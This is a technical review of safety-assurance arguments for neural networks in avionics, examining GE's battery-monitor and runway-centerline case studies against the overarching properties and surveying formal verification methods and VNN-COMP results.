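The most important gap concerned what counts as a failure. In the 2023 argument, a failure mode was an "aberrant" behavior of the component that could contribute to a hazard. But a network that is working normally can still give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen, and that error is not aberrant. The revised argument replaces failure modes with failure conditions, which include any behavior of the component that can contribute to an unacceptable impact, even behavior that engineers would otherwise consider acceptable.

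This wider definition made the old premise C2 unworkable. Under that premise, the component's own requirements had to mitigate every identified failure, but a network that gives a wrong answer to an ordinary image usually cannot detect the error. The input filter does not help either, since it should let ordinary images through. Something outside the component has to catch the error, so the 2026 version of C2 also allows requirements on the downstream component to mitigate a failure condition. In the example, the flight management system receives outputs from three networks with separate cameras and must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

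The team also made smaller changes. It added the assumptions about pre-processing because the runway network, unlike the abstract component of 2023, depends on heavily reduced images. The Intent argument already required development data free of malicious or incorrect samples, and it now also requires the data to suit the foreseeable operating conditions. The Correctness argument covers both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

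The revised C2 is more realistic than the original, but it changes what the applicant can claim. A network component that depends on a downstream check has Innocuity only as part of a system that includes the check. If a manufacturer moved the same component, with the same weights, to an aircraft without the check, the argument would no longer hold.

### Hybrid certification

The argument covers only the network component, so an applicant needs some other basis for approving the rest of the system. Paul and colleagues adopted the hybrid approach from the drone study, in which the applicant uses the overarching properties for the network component and may use existing standards for everything else: DO-178C for conventional software, DO-254 for electronic hardware and ARP4754A for the system as a whole. The applicant may also use the properties for some of these other parts.

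This approach applies the overarching properties only to the neural-network component, which the traditional standards do not fit. It also creates boundaries between parts, where a problem could be missed because neither method covers it. Paul and colleagues warn that the applicant must ensure an adequate standard covers the integration of the parts, and that the planning documents must state which approach applies to each part. They expect that the traditional standards can handle integration.

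The borders matter most for Innocuity. Under the 2026 report, the applicant has to show only that suitable downstream requirements exist. The separate verification of the flight management system covers whether it meets them. This division of labor is reasonable, but it makes the claim about the network component depend on work outside its argument, which another company may have done.

All three property arguments must also use the same context, meaning the same information about the component and its use. An applicant could not combine an argument for Correctness in daytime landings with one for Innocuity in landings at any hour.

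Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, proposes the same division for controllers that learn by trial and error. The division carries over easily because it does not depend on how a network was trained. But as Sherifi notes, such a controller learns by interacting with an environment instead of from a fixed data set, so an applicant would have to restate premises A3 and B1 in terms of that environment.

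### Testing the Innocuity inference

The 2026 report concludes "by contradiction" that no part of the network component can lead to an unacceptable impact. Let F be the set of all the component's failure conditions and I the set that the safety assessment has identified. Premise C1 then says that F ⊆ I, or that nothing in F is missing from I. The full inference has five steps:

1. Suppose that some part of the component, which no requirement calls for, can lead to an unacceptable impact.
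2. The behavior through which it does so is a failure condition by definition, so it belongs to F.
3. By C1, it also belongs to I.
4. By C2, a requirement on the network component or the downstream component mitigates it.
5. Both components meet their requirements, so the behavior cannot lead to an unacceptable impact, which contradicts step 1.

The inference is logically valid, provided that "mitigates" means reducing the effect to an acceptable level. But without C1 it stops at step 2. Suppose assessors identify forty failure conditions and engineers mitigate them all, but the network also mistakes fresh tire marks for the centerline, a forty-first condition that nobody has thought of. C2 is still true, because it concerns only identified conditions, and every requirement may be satisfied, but the airplane can still leave the runway. The applicant may conclude from C2 and satisfied requirements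 alone only that none of the *identified* failure conditions can do unacceptable harm.

In a footnote, the team concedes that it is hard to prove mathematically that assessors have identified all possible failure conditions of a non-deterministic system in the real world. A frozen network may be deterministic, but the difficulty remains because the network can meet such varied situations. For the runway example, the team lists two failure conditions of the network, a lack of robustness and inputs unlike the training data, and states that others exist but that specifying them was outside the project's scope. The example therefore illustrates the form of the argument but does not establish C1.

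Nobody can prove that the safety assessment of a conventional product is complete either, so rejecting the argument for this reason alone would mean rejecting much of current practice. But tracing and structural coverage give conventional developers a second chance to find a surplus function that the assessors overlooked. Without that second chance, the argument must rely on C1 for assurance that several kinds of evidence normally provide together.

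Step 5 relies on the Correctness argument and therefore on B2, the premise that the qualification data represent the operating conditions. If they do not, the component may meet its requirements on the test data but violate them in flight, and a mitigation that depends on those requirements may also fail. The 2026 revision reduces this problem. Where the mitigation is a requirement on conventional downstream software, engineers can verify it by established methods, without relying on the network's behavior on a sample of images.

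An assessor could try to make C1 easier to satisfy by classifying failures by their effect instead of their cause. If the network component can affect the aircraft only through the numbers it sends, then it can fail only by sending no numbers, sending wrong ones or sending them at the wrong time. This list is complete, and it covers failures caused by the tire marks even if nobody anticipated them. C2 then becomes harder to satisfy, because to mitigate "wrong numbers" as a single failure condition, the rest of the system must catch every dangerously wrong output, whatever its cause, even when all three networks agree because they have made the same mistake.

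## From aircraft hazards to requirements on a network

The generic premises refer to requirements, failure conditions and data without specifying them. Engineers have to specify these for each network, starting from what could go wrong with the aircraft. The two GE reports do this for their examples, the level D battery monitor of 2023 and the hypothetical level A runway system of 2026.

Both teams carried out a functional hazard assessment. They considered the loss and undetected malfunction of each function in every phase of flight, then wrote requirements to mitigate the failure conditions they found.

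### A backup battery for the flight recorder

A flight data recorder should keep recording when an emergency cuts off the aircraft's electrical power. A recorder independent power supply runs the recorder from a battery for ten minutes when this happens. Paul and colleagues designed one with a battery health monitor, which should lengthen the time between maintenance visits by avoiding unnecessary charging and discharging.

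The monitor contains two neural networks. One estimates the battery's state of charge, which is the charge remaining as a share of its present capacity. The other estimates its state of health, which is its present capacity as a percentage of its capacity when new. The monitor orders a recharge when the state of charge falls to 30% and signals that the battery needs replacing when the state of health falls below 70%.

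The hazard assessment identified two failure conditions: the unit cannot supply backup power, or it supplies backup power when it isn't needed. The FAA's minimum standard for this equipment classifies both as minor, which makes the system level D. The networks could contribute mainly to the first condition. If either estimate is missing or wrong, the monitor may leave a weak battery uncharged or in service, and the recorder may then stop in an emergency.

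The team gathered stakeholders' needs from four published standards and added its own business aim of cheaper maintenance. From these it wrote 20 system requirements, such as the ten minutes of power and an operating range of −15 to 55 °C. The team left neural networks out of all 20 because it did not want system requirements to dictate the implementation.

The team then wrote 29 high-level software requirements for the monitor, most of which concern its inputs, outputs and thresholds. Numerical limits let a tester check for the hazards. The recharge requirement, for example, has a tolerance of three percentage points, so a monitor that orders a recharge at a true charge of 32% passes and one that waits until 25% fails. The replacement threshold has a tolerance of one percentage point.

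Seven of the 29 requirements are derived. Two specify that the monitor must use neural networks. Four concern training data, which the team added during development after seeing how much the networks depended on the data. Each network's training set must contain values from 0% to 100% of the quantity it estimates, with no gap larger than 0.5%. Without the full range, a network would have to extrapolate, and gaps within the range could make it less accurate. The seventh requires the monitor to call for maintenance if the battery's voltage drops below 17 volts, as a fallback that does not depend on either network.

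The two system-level safety requirements state only that each failure condition "shall be considered" minor, so they specify no behavior to build or test. The software requirements provide the mitigation, and the report's appendix links six of these requirements to the loss of backup power.

The appendices also contain slips. The team wrote its requirements a second time in a controlled form of English that a database can read, and the two versions disagree. The system requirement for recharging gives a threshold of 30% in one version and 35% in the other. The database version also omits the limit on gaps in the state-of-health data and repeats the preceding requirement instead. Such slips do little harm in a research project, but in an application, an argument for Intent would have to exclude them.

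### How well the battery data fit the requirements

The team trained both networks on public data from four small lithium-ion batteries, which NASA researchers had repeatedly charged and discharged in a laboratory until the batteries wore out. The data cover much less than the requirements demand or allow.

| Quantity | Range in the requirements | Laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| State of health | Training values from 0% to 100% | Tests stopped at about 70% |
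| Battery voltage | Inputs from 0 to 40 V | Charged to 4.2 V, discharged to about 2.7 V or somewhat lower |
| Time since last charge | Inputs up to 10,000 hours | About an hour per discharge at the stated current |
| Temperature | −15 to 55 °C | "Room temperature" in one passage, "different temperatures" in another |

The most serious gap is in state of health. The monitor must recognize batteries whose state of health has fallen below 70%, but the tests ended at about that level. The training set therefore had few or no examples of these batteries and could not have met the team's own requirement.

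The voltages do not match either. A unit that calls for maintenance below 17 volts must contain a much larger battery than the ones NASA tested. The software could scale the readings down to suit the networks, but Paul and colleagues do not describe such a step.

The team also wrote requirements to keep unsuitable inputs away from the networks. The monitor must report a failure if the voltage, temperature or current is outside its permitted range. But a permitted range of 0 to 40 volts lets through many readings unlike any in the training data. Checking each reading separately also misses unusual combinations, such as a normal voltage with a current that never accompanied it in training. Paul and colleagues write that no decision should depend on a network whose input lies outside the bounds of its training data, but their published limits do not achieve this.

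The state-of-health network takes seven inputs, including voltage, current, temperature and the number of charging cycles so far. The team trained it on three of the batteries and tested it on the fourth. The state-of-charge network takes 25 inputs, five measurements at each of five moments, and the team trained it on a single battery and tested it on the other three. Testing a network on a battery not used in its training is sensible, but four batteries are too few to show how much performance varies between batteries. The report presents the results only as curves of predicted and true values, without error figures, so readers cannot tell whether either network met its tolerance.

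### What the battery case taught the team

Paul and colleagues found that the overarching properties changed the order and emphasis of their work. In an ordinary level D project, engineers write and check high-level requirements and then review them against the safety assessment. Because of the Innocuity premises, the team instead looked for ways each network could fail, and as a result wrote more derived requirements than a level D project would normally have.

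They also note that the numerical measure of error minimized in training only approximates what people want from the network. One such measure is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the network's answers and the correct ones. A battery monitor could have a low mean squared error if it is very accurate at 90% charge but poor near 30%, where the decision to recharge depends on it.

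Developers who lack data for some conditions can create synthetic examples. Paul and colleagues warn that these may differ from real inputs and teach the network the wrong relationship. The warning applies strongly to the runway system because all its images are synthetic.

The team thought that extending the approach to higher assurance levels "seems feasible". The runway study was its attempt to find out.

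### A network that finds the runway centerline

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* chose its example by scoring four candidates. Criteria such as the complexity of the AI, an existing implementation and the prospects for publication had the highest weight. Safety criticality had a low weight, and existing verification evidence had none. The choice suited a study of how to write arguments, but the study started with little evidence to put into them.

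The system might be needed if the pilots were incapacitated. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and each sends images to a separate network. The networks output the crosstrack position *d*, the sideways distance from the centerline in meters, and the heading angle *θ* between the airplane and the centerline in degrees. Both are zero when the airplane is on the centerline and pointing along it. The team assumed level A because a failure could be catastrophic whether or not a person was available to override the system.

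The team used a public model and data set from researchers at Stanford rather than training its own network. The researchers had recorded the images in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, using a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. The camera took one picture per second as the plane moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport in morning, afternoon, overcast and night scenes. The combined data set has 179,327 training images, or about 50 hours of recording, and 26,396 test images.

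The Stanford researchers wanted to analyze the network with Marabou, a verifier that can handle only limited complexity, so they made its input very small. They processed each picture in four steps:

1. Crop out the sky and the airplane's nose.
2. Resize the picture to 128 by 256 pixels and convert it to shades of gray.
3. Divide it into 128 boxes of 16 by 16 pixels, and replace each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. This leaves an image of 8 by 16 pixels.
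4. Shift all the values by the same amount so that their average is 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

Averaging only the brightest pixels preserves thin painted lines. Suppose a box contains 240 pixels of asphalt with brightness 0.3 and 16 pixels of white paint with brightness 0.9. The ordinary average is about 0.34, which is hard to tell from bare asphalt, but the average of the 16 brightest is 0.9. The last step removes differences in overall brightness between pictures.

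The processing also discards information. A small patch of glare in a box can produce the same value as a piece of the centerline, and the value does not indicate where in the box the bright pixels were. Training cannot make the network distinguish two scenes that the processing reduces to the same small image.

The network has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, followed by the two outputs. If the layer of 128 holds the pixel values, the network has 2,290 weights and biases, far fewer than the millions in many image networks. The GE team studied the version trained on all four lighting conditions, but it also reported scores (lower is better) for four specialist networks, each trained on one condition.

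| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all conditions scores 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. It does better at night than the night specialist, but slightly worse than each daytime specialist in that specialist's own conditions. A single score for all the test images would be about 6.4, which would not show how much worse the network is at night.

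The network saw all four lighting conditions in training, so these results show only that it can handle new pictures of familiar conditions. The 2026 report goes further and takes them as a sign that the network can generalize across lighting conditions. The specialists' results are better evidence of what happens in unfamiliar conditions. Those trained in daylight did well in other kinds of daylight, but their scores at night were more than 15 times worse than in any daytime condition. A network trained on all four conditions could fail just as badly in a fifth, such as snow, and these test images could not reveal it.

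### From incorrect steering to training data

The hazard assessment has three levels: the whole alignment system, the runway perception subsystems (each consisting of a network and its input filter) and the network itself. The team lists two failure conditions at each level and classifies all six as catastrophic. One chain leads from a dangerous event on the runway to a requirement on the training data:

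1. **Incorrect lateral steering.** The system steers the airplane the wrong way and cannot complete a safe landing.
2. **Hazardously misleading correction data.** Together, the three perception subsystems give the flight management system values of *d* or *θ* that lead it to calculate the wrong path.
3. **Robustness failure in a network.** Ordinary disturbances that were missing from the training data, such as noise, tilt or stretching in an image, cause the network to produce wrong values.
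4. **A derived requirement.** The training data must include augmentation that covers every known, non-adversarial variation in the input that can affect the output under foreseeable operating conditions.

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of existing examples to the training set. Developers might tilt a runway image slightly and keep the same correct answer, so the network learns to ignore the tilt. "Non-adversarial" excludes changes that an attacker designs to fool the network.

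Robustness belongs in the safety case because a fragile network could send the airplane off the runway, and this chain lets engineers trace the requirement back to that event. It is a derived requirement because the higher-level requirements don't mention noise or tilt, and the concern arises only from the decision to use a neural network.

The last step of the chain is the weakest because the requirement governs how developers train the network rather than how the finished network behaves. A team could add every known variation to its training data and still produce a network that gives wrong answers when an image is tilted. Correctness would require evidence only that the team had augmented the data, although the overarching properties are supposed to be properties of the product.

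A requirement on behavior would need numbers. In an invented example, suppose the airplane can stray 10 meters from the centerline before a wheel leaves the runway, and that wind and delays in steering could use up 7 of those meters. The position estimate may then be wrong by at most 3 meters. Engineers could allow an error of 2 meters on an undisturbed image *x*, and allow a disturbance that turns it into *x*′ to change the estimate by at most 1 meter more. If *D* is the network's estimate and *d* is the true position, which the disturbance does not affect, then:

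|*D*(*x*′) − *d*| ≤ |*D*(*x*′) − *D*(*x*)| + |*D*(*x*) − *d*| ≤ 1 + 2 = 3 meters

The 2-meter limit is an accuracy requirement, and the 1-meter limit is a local robustness requirement. Both come from how much error the airplane can tolerate, so evidence that the network meets them would help show that incorrect steering is prevented. The team's requirement has no such limits, and it does not specify which variations count as known, how large they may be, or whether developers should apply them to the original pictures or to the 8-by-16 images. A footnote in the 2026 report calls the requirement notional and says that analyzing its quality is outside the project's scope.

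The public network does not appear to meet even this requirement. The Stanford researchers trained it before the GE team wrote the requirement, and the account of its training mentions no augmentation.

The appendix, which encodes the hazards and requirements for a database, also fails to link the augmentation requirement to any hazard, although the main text links it to the hazard of misleading correction data. An engineer who searched the database for unmitigated hazards would therefore find this one.

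The team's other failure condition for the network concerns inputs unlike the training data, for example after someone recalibrates or replaces a sensor. The input filter should block these images, so that the network produces no output instead of a wrong one. But if all three channels lose their data at once, the consequence is also catastrophic. The team wrote no requirement for how often the filter may block good images or let bad ones through. It lists as an open question how to define off-nominal inputs for complex data such as images.

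### What the runway requirements leave out

The system requirement is that each perception subsystem compute the angle between the airplane and the runway centerline during approach and landing. The high-level requirement on the network is almost the same, but applies when the network receives a filtered image. Both omit the crosstrack position, even though it is one of the network's two outputs and steering depends on it.

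An airplane that is parallel to the centerline but 12 meters to one side has a heading angle of zero. A network that output the correct angle and the wrong position would satisfy the written requirements, and the flight management system could keep the airplane on course for the edge of the runway. Under the overarching properties, the component would have a flaw in Intent. Testing against those requirements would not expose the flaw, because the testers would have no reason to check the position.

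The requirements also set no tolerance. Taken literally, "compute the angle" requires the exact value, which no trained network will always produce. If an approximate value is acceptable, nobody can tell whether an error of half a degree or ten degrees is a failure. These requirements therefore do not meet the generic argument's premise that requirements must be verifiable. The battery requirements, written for a much less critical system, did include tolerances.

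Another mismatch concerns the phase of flight. As written, the requirement calls for an angle during approach, which the team defines as lasting from the start of the approach procedure to the landing flare, when the airplane is still in the air. But the function is supposed to begin after touchdown, and the hazard assessment covers only landing. The network also has no training data for approach, because all the training images show an airplane already on the runway.

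An applicant would be expected to add much more to these examples. The omissions still affect the demonstration, because the two outputs and the size of their errors connect the network to the hazard.

### What an error score of 15.7 means

The scores in the table combine the squared errors of both outputs. The position error is in meters and the heading error is in degrees, so the score has no physical unit. Whether the score is the sum or the average of the two mean squared errors is unclear from its description. Taking the square root of a mean squared error gives a typical error. If the score is the sum, 15.7 could mean a typical position error of about 4 meters with perfect headings, a typical heading error of about 4 degrees with perfect positions, or typical errors of about 2.8 meters and 2.8 degrees together. If it is the average, the typical error could be as high as 5.6 meters with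 perfect headings, or 5.6 degrees with perfect positions.

The score penalizes a position error of 4 meters and a heading error of 4 degrees equally, but their consequences differ. The position error puts the airplane a fixed distance out of place. The heading error, if uncorrected, would move it about 7 meters sideways for every 100 meters it rolled. The relative weight of the two errors depends on the choice of units. With position in feet instead of meters, the same position errors would contribute almost eleven times as much to the score.

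The training program minimized the same combined score, so the units also influenced what the network learned. The score treated one meter as equivalent to one degree, although no stakeholder had decided that they were equally dangerous. This is an example of what Paul and colleagues warned about in 2023, that a training measure only approximates people's real purpose.

Squaring also makes differences in error look larger. The night score is four to six times the daytime scores, although the 2026 report describes the night performance as "an order worse". If both kinds of error grew in proportion, the typical error at night was a little over twice as large. That may be too much for a level A function, or it may be acceptable on a wide runway, but nobody can decide without a tolerance for each output.

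An average also hides rare large errors, which matter most when one wrong answer could contribute to an accident. A network that is off by 1 meter on 99 images and by 30 meters on the hundredth has a mean squared error of about 10, roughly the same as a network that is always off by 3.2 meters. To support a safety claim, the team would need to report the errors in *d* and *θ* separately, along with the largest errors and how often each output exceeded its limit.

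### One camera for a design with three

All the training images come from the right wing, but the design also has cameras on the left wing and the nose. When the airplane is centered, the centerline appears to the left in right-wing images, so the network learns to associate that position with *d* = 0. Given an image from the nose camera with the line straight ahead, the network would probably place the airplane to the left of the centerline. An image from the left wing would produce a larger error.

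If engineers installed the same network in all three channels, the channels could disagree even on a perfect landing. They would need a separate network for each camera, or a reliable way to convert images from one camera's view to another's. The team describes no networks or results for the other two cameras, so its figures apply to at most one channel of the proposed design.

The test images are also limited because they come from the same simulator, runway and camera as the training images. The Stanford researchers set them aside for developing and comparing networks, so they count as development data under the generic argument. The GE team did not assemble the independent qualification data that its argument requires, and it had no images from a real aircraft.

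### How far the two cases got

Neither study formally verified its networks, although both had networks that might have allowed it. Paul and colleagues looked for a battery model simple enough for formal analysis, and the Stanford researchers shrank the runway images for the same reason. The GE reports mention verifiers only when they discuss other people's work or explain how the images became so small. Their appendices contain requirements, hazard worksheets and database definitions, but no proofs.

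Neither study completed an argument with evidence for every premise. The 2023 team came closer, adapting all three arguments to the state-of-charge network, but left goals in its diagrams without evidence. In the same report, the team claims to demonstrate that the battery system has the overarching properties. The goals without evidence contradict this claim, as does the lack of error figures to compare with the tolerances.

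The 2026 team revised the generic arguments but did not write a version for the runway system. Its appendix defines a database format for an Intent argument but leaves it empty, and defines no format for Correctness or Innocuity. The team explains that engineers could use the database to assemble an assurance case once evidence is available, but acknowledges that several difficult questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments.

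## What formal verification can prove about a network

Formal verification could supply some of the evidence that both GE examples lack. A test shows what a network does with one input, while a verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a set, even an infinite one. A successful proof gives a theorem about a mathematical function. To use it as evidence for Correctness, an applicant still has to argue that the theorem expresses a requirement on the component.

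### The question a verifier answers

Let N be the function that a network computes. The user chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to show that:

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y

Most verifiers do this by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Ruling out every counterexample proves the statement. A run can also find a counterexample, or end without an answer because time ran out or the method was too coarse. Ending without an answer is not evidence for or against the statement.

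X is often a box, which sets a permitted range for each input. For the runway network, X could contain every image in which each pixel differs by at most 0.05 from the same pixel in a given picture. Y could contain every position estimate within 1 meter of the network's estimate for that picture. Together, these sets define a local robustness requirement like the one in the previous section.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false statement. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory.

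### How a verifier finds a proof

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the claim is that y ≤ 1.5. The claim is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this range. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each range from 0 to 1, so adding their intervals gives [0, 2]. Interval bounds therefore fail to prove the claim, since 2 is above 1.5. They are too loose because they treat the neurons as independent, although no single x makes both outputs equal to 1.

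Splitting X at x = 0 solves the problem:

- If x is in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1].
- If x is in [0, 1], ReLU(x) is in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is again in [0, 1].

The halves cover all of X, which proves the claim. A branch-and-bound verifier automates this process by calculating bounds, splitting any piece whose bounds are inconclusive, and repeating. It can split an input's range or split on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative. Splitting inputs works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 128 pixels once would create 2¹²⁸ pieces, so verifiers for image networks usually split neurons.

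Linear bounds reduce the need to split because they preserve how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the same reason, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which proves the claim without splitting.

Exact search treats each neuron as a choice between two linear formulas. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here it searches for choices that permit y > 1.5. The example has four combinations. If only the first neuron is active, y = x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both can be active only at x = 0, where y = 0. No value of x makes both sums negative, so none of the four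 combinations permits a counterexample.

Integer programming uses equations and inequalities to express the same choices. If a neuron's sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output r must satisfy r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ ub and r ≤ s − l(1 − b), where b is 0 or 1. These constraints force r = s when b = 1 and r = 0 when b = 0.

Each neuron's either-or condition creates two cases, so n neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these conditions as the main obstacle for SMT solvers. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that extends the simplex method for linear problems and delays choosing between cases. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output values to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies and splits a neuron into cases only when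 necessary. Many neurons never need splitting, including any whose sum keeps the same sign throughout X.

### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

The first major demonstration in aviation concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its logic is a huge table of advisories. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that even a heavily reduced version of the horizontal table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for current avionics computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, to approximate the table. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, including the distance and direction to the other aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

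Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write down X and Y. In a hypothetical example, X could contain every encounter in which another aircraft is straight ahead, close and approaching, and Y could require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. *Reluplex* tested ten properties of this general kind on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

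VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organizers run verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The ACAS Xu problems are now among the easy ones. They consist of 186 checks: four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. In 2026, three verifiers solved every check within the 116-second limit, and the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved many of them in about two seconds each. The three verifiers proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

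If the 47 refuted properties were requirements, the networks that violate them would lack Correctness. A counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to investigate but does not show how common such encounters are. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe an exact method for measuring the share of X in which a network misbehaves. It took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Random sampling came within 1% of the exact answers in under 16 minutes, but an estimate from samples is not a proof. Even proofs of all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions, because each property concerns a single advisory rather than a whole encounter.

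α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the contest's regular track. Its results on some of the networks show how much the difficulty varies.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing network with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
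| Collins predictor of equipment life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN completed every check on VGG16 but left more than a third of the checks unresolved on transformers with about two thousand times fewer parameters. Difficulty also depends on the architecture and on the size of X, and some of the VGG16 checks let only a single pixel vary. The contest also includes networks that researchers rewrote so that more neurons can change sign within X, which makes them harder to verify even though they compute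 exactly the same function as the originals.

Collins Aerospace contributed the predictor of equipment life as a realistic aviation problem. The properties to check include robustness to errors in 2 to 16 of the inputs and "if-then" rules, which require the predicted life to fall in a certain range when the sensor readings fall in given ranges. Seven verifiers solved all 62 checks. These results make some older assessments out of date, such as the 2023 view of Durand and colleagues that formal verifiers were too slow for real aerospace networks and limited to small, simple architectures. Durand and colleagues also objected that most methods cover noise in individual pixels but miss changes in brightness or scale, a gap that faster verifiers do not close.

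### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic problem that no known method always solves quickly. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

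A small network can encode any 3-SAT problem, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" is violated only when a and b are false and c is true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. One such neuron per clause, plus two per variable to detect values other than 0 and 1, is enough for the network's output to show whether an input solves the problem. Proving that no input produces the output that indicates a solution therefore proves that the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

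Unless a fast method exists for all NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists doubt, every sound and complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks, even on faster computers. But this result is about the worst case, and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

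NP-completeness also doesn't set a maximum network size. Levy and Perl conclude from it that exact methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but VGG16 is far larger than that. Christensen and colleagues cite a fairer conclusion from an earlier comparison of methods for collision avoidance, which found that no existing verifier is both complete and scalable.

An applicant therefore cannot assume that a proof will finish, and needs a plan for the checks that remain unresolved. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that a network for classifying small photographs, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, was right on 83.5% of undisturbed pictures. α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer was both right and stable for 66.0% of pictures. For a similar network trained to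 withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### No formula for a runway image

A network that estimates position from runway images is harder to verify than ACAS Xu, even if the computation is easy, because its inputs are pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) explains that specifying the input set X would require defining all the images that look like a runway. No known formula does this, and one that also gave the correct position for each image would make the network unnecessary.

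Letting X contain every possible image does not solve the problem, because nearly all of those images are random speckle with no correct position, so nobody can say what Y should be. A verifier might prove that the position estimate never exceeds 15 meters for any image, but one line of ordinary code could enforce the same limit. Researchers therefore replace the set of runway images with something they can define.

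A **local robustness** check covers a small box around a known image x₀. The verifier tries to prove that |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ for every image x whose pixels all lie within ε of those in x₀. The known images can come from a real camera, and nobody has to define a runway. But the proof does not show that N(x₀) is correct. A network that always answered "on the centerline" would pass every local robustness check, so the applicant must also show that the network is accurate on the original images.

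The boxes are also extremely small compared with the space of possible images. Suppose a verifier proved local robustness with ε = 0.05 around all 26,396 test images for the runway network in the previous section. Each image has 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so it is a point in a 128-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. Each box is 0.1 wide in every dimension and has a volume of 0.1¹²⁸, or 10⁻¹²⁸. Together, the boxes fill at most:

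26,396 × 10⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹²⁴

of the cube, and less if any of them overlap.

The boxes' tiny volume does not determine how likely they are to contain an image captured in flight, because a camera on a runway never produces most of the images in the cube. The boxes could contain nearly all the images in flight if those very closely resemble the test images, or almost none if they don't. Engineers could find out by collecting new images and counting how many fall inside a box. This condition is demanding because all 128 pixels must be close to those of the same test image. If each pixel had a 99% chance of being close enough, independently of the others, only about 28% of new images would qualify.

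Ordinary changes can also take an image far outside its box. When the painted line in the earlier example moves from one patch of asphalt to the next, both brightness values change by about 0.6, twelve times the permitted 0.05. Raising ε to 0.6 would not help, because the box would then include images that should have different answers.

Engineers can instead define X by physical changes, but the provable range may still be tiny. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network identifies objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. The proofs cover movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter, or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

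A generative model replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. Katz and colleagues used one to verify a runway-taxiing network that receives 8-by-16-pixel images. The images come from the same simulated airport and type of airplane as in the GE example. They trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a 200-meter stretch of runway. The generator takes the airplane's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for other variations, such as which part of a centerline dash is visible. Joining it to the taxiing network produces a network with four inputs instead of 128, and engineers can specify a range for each.

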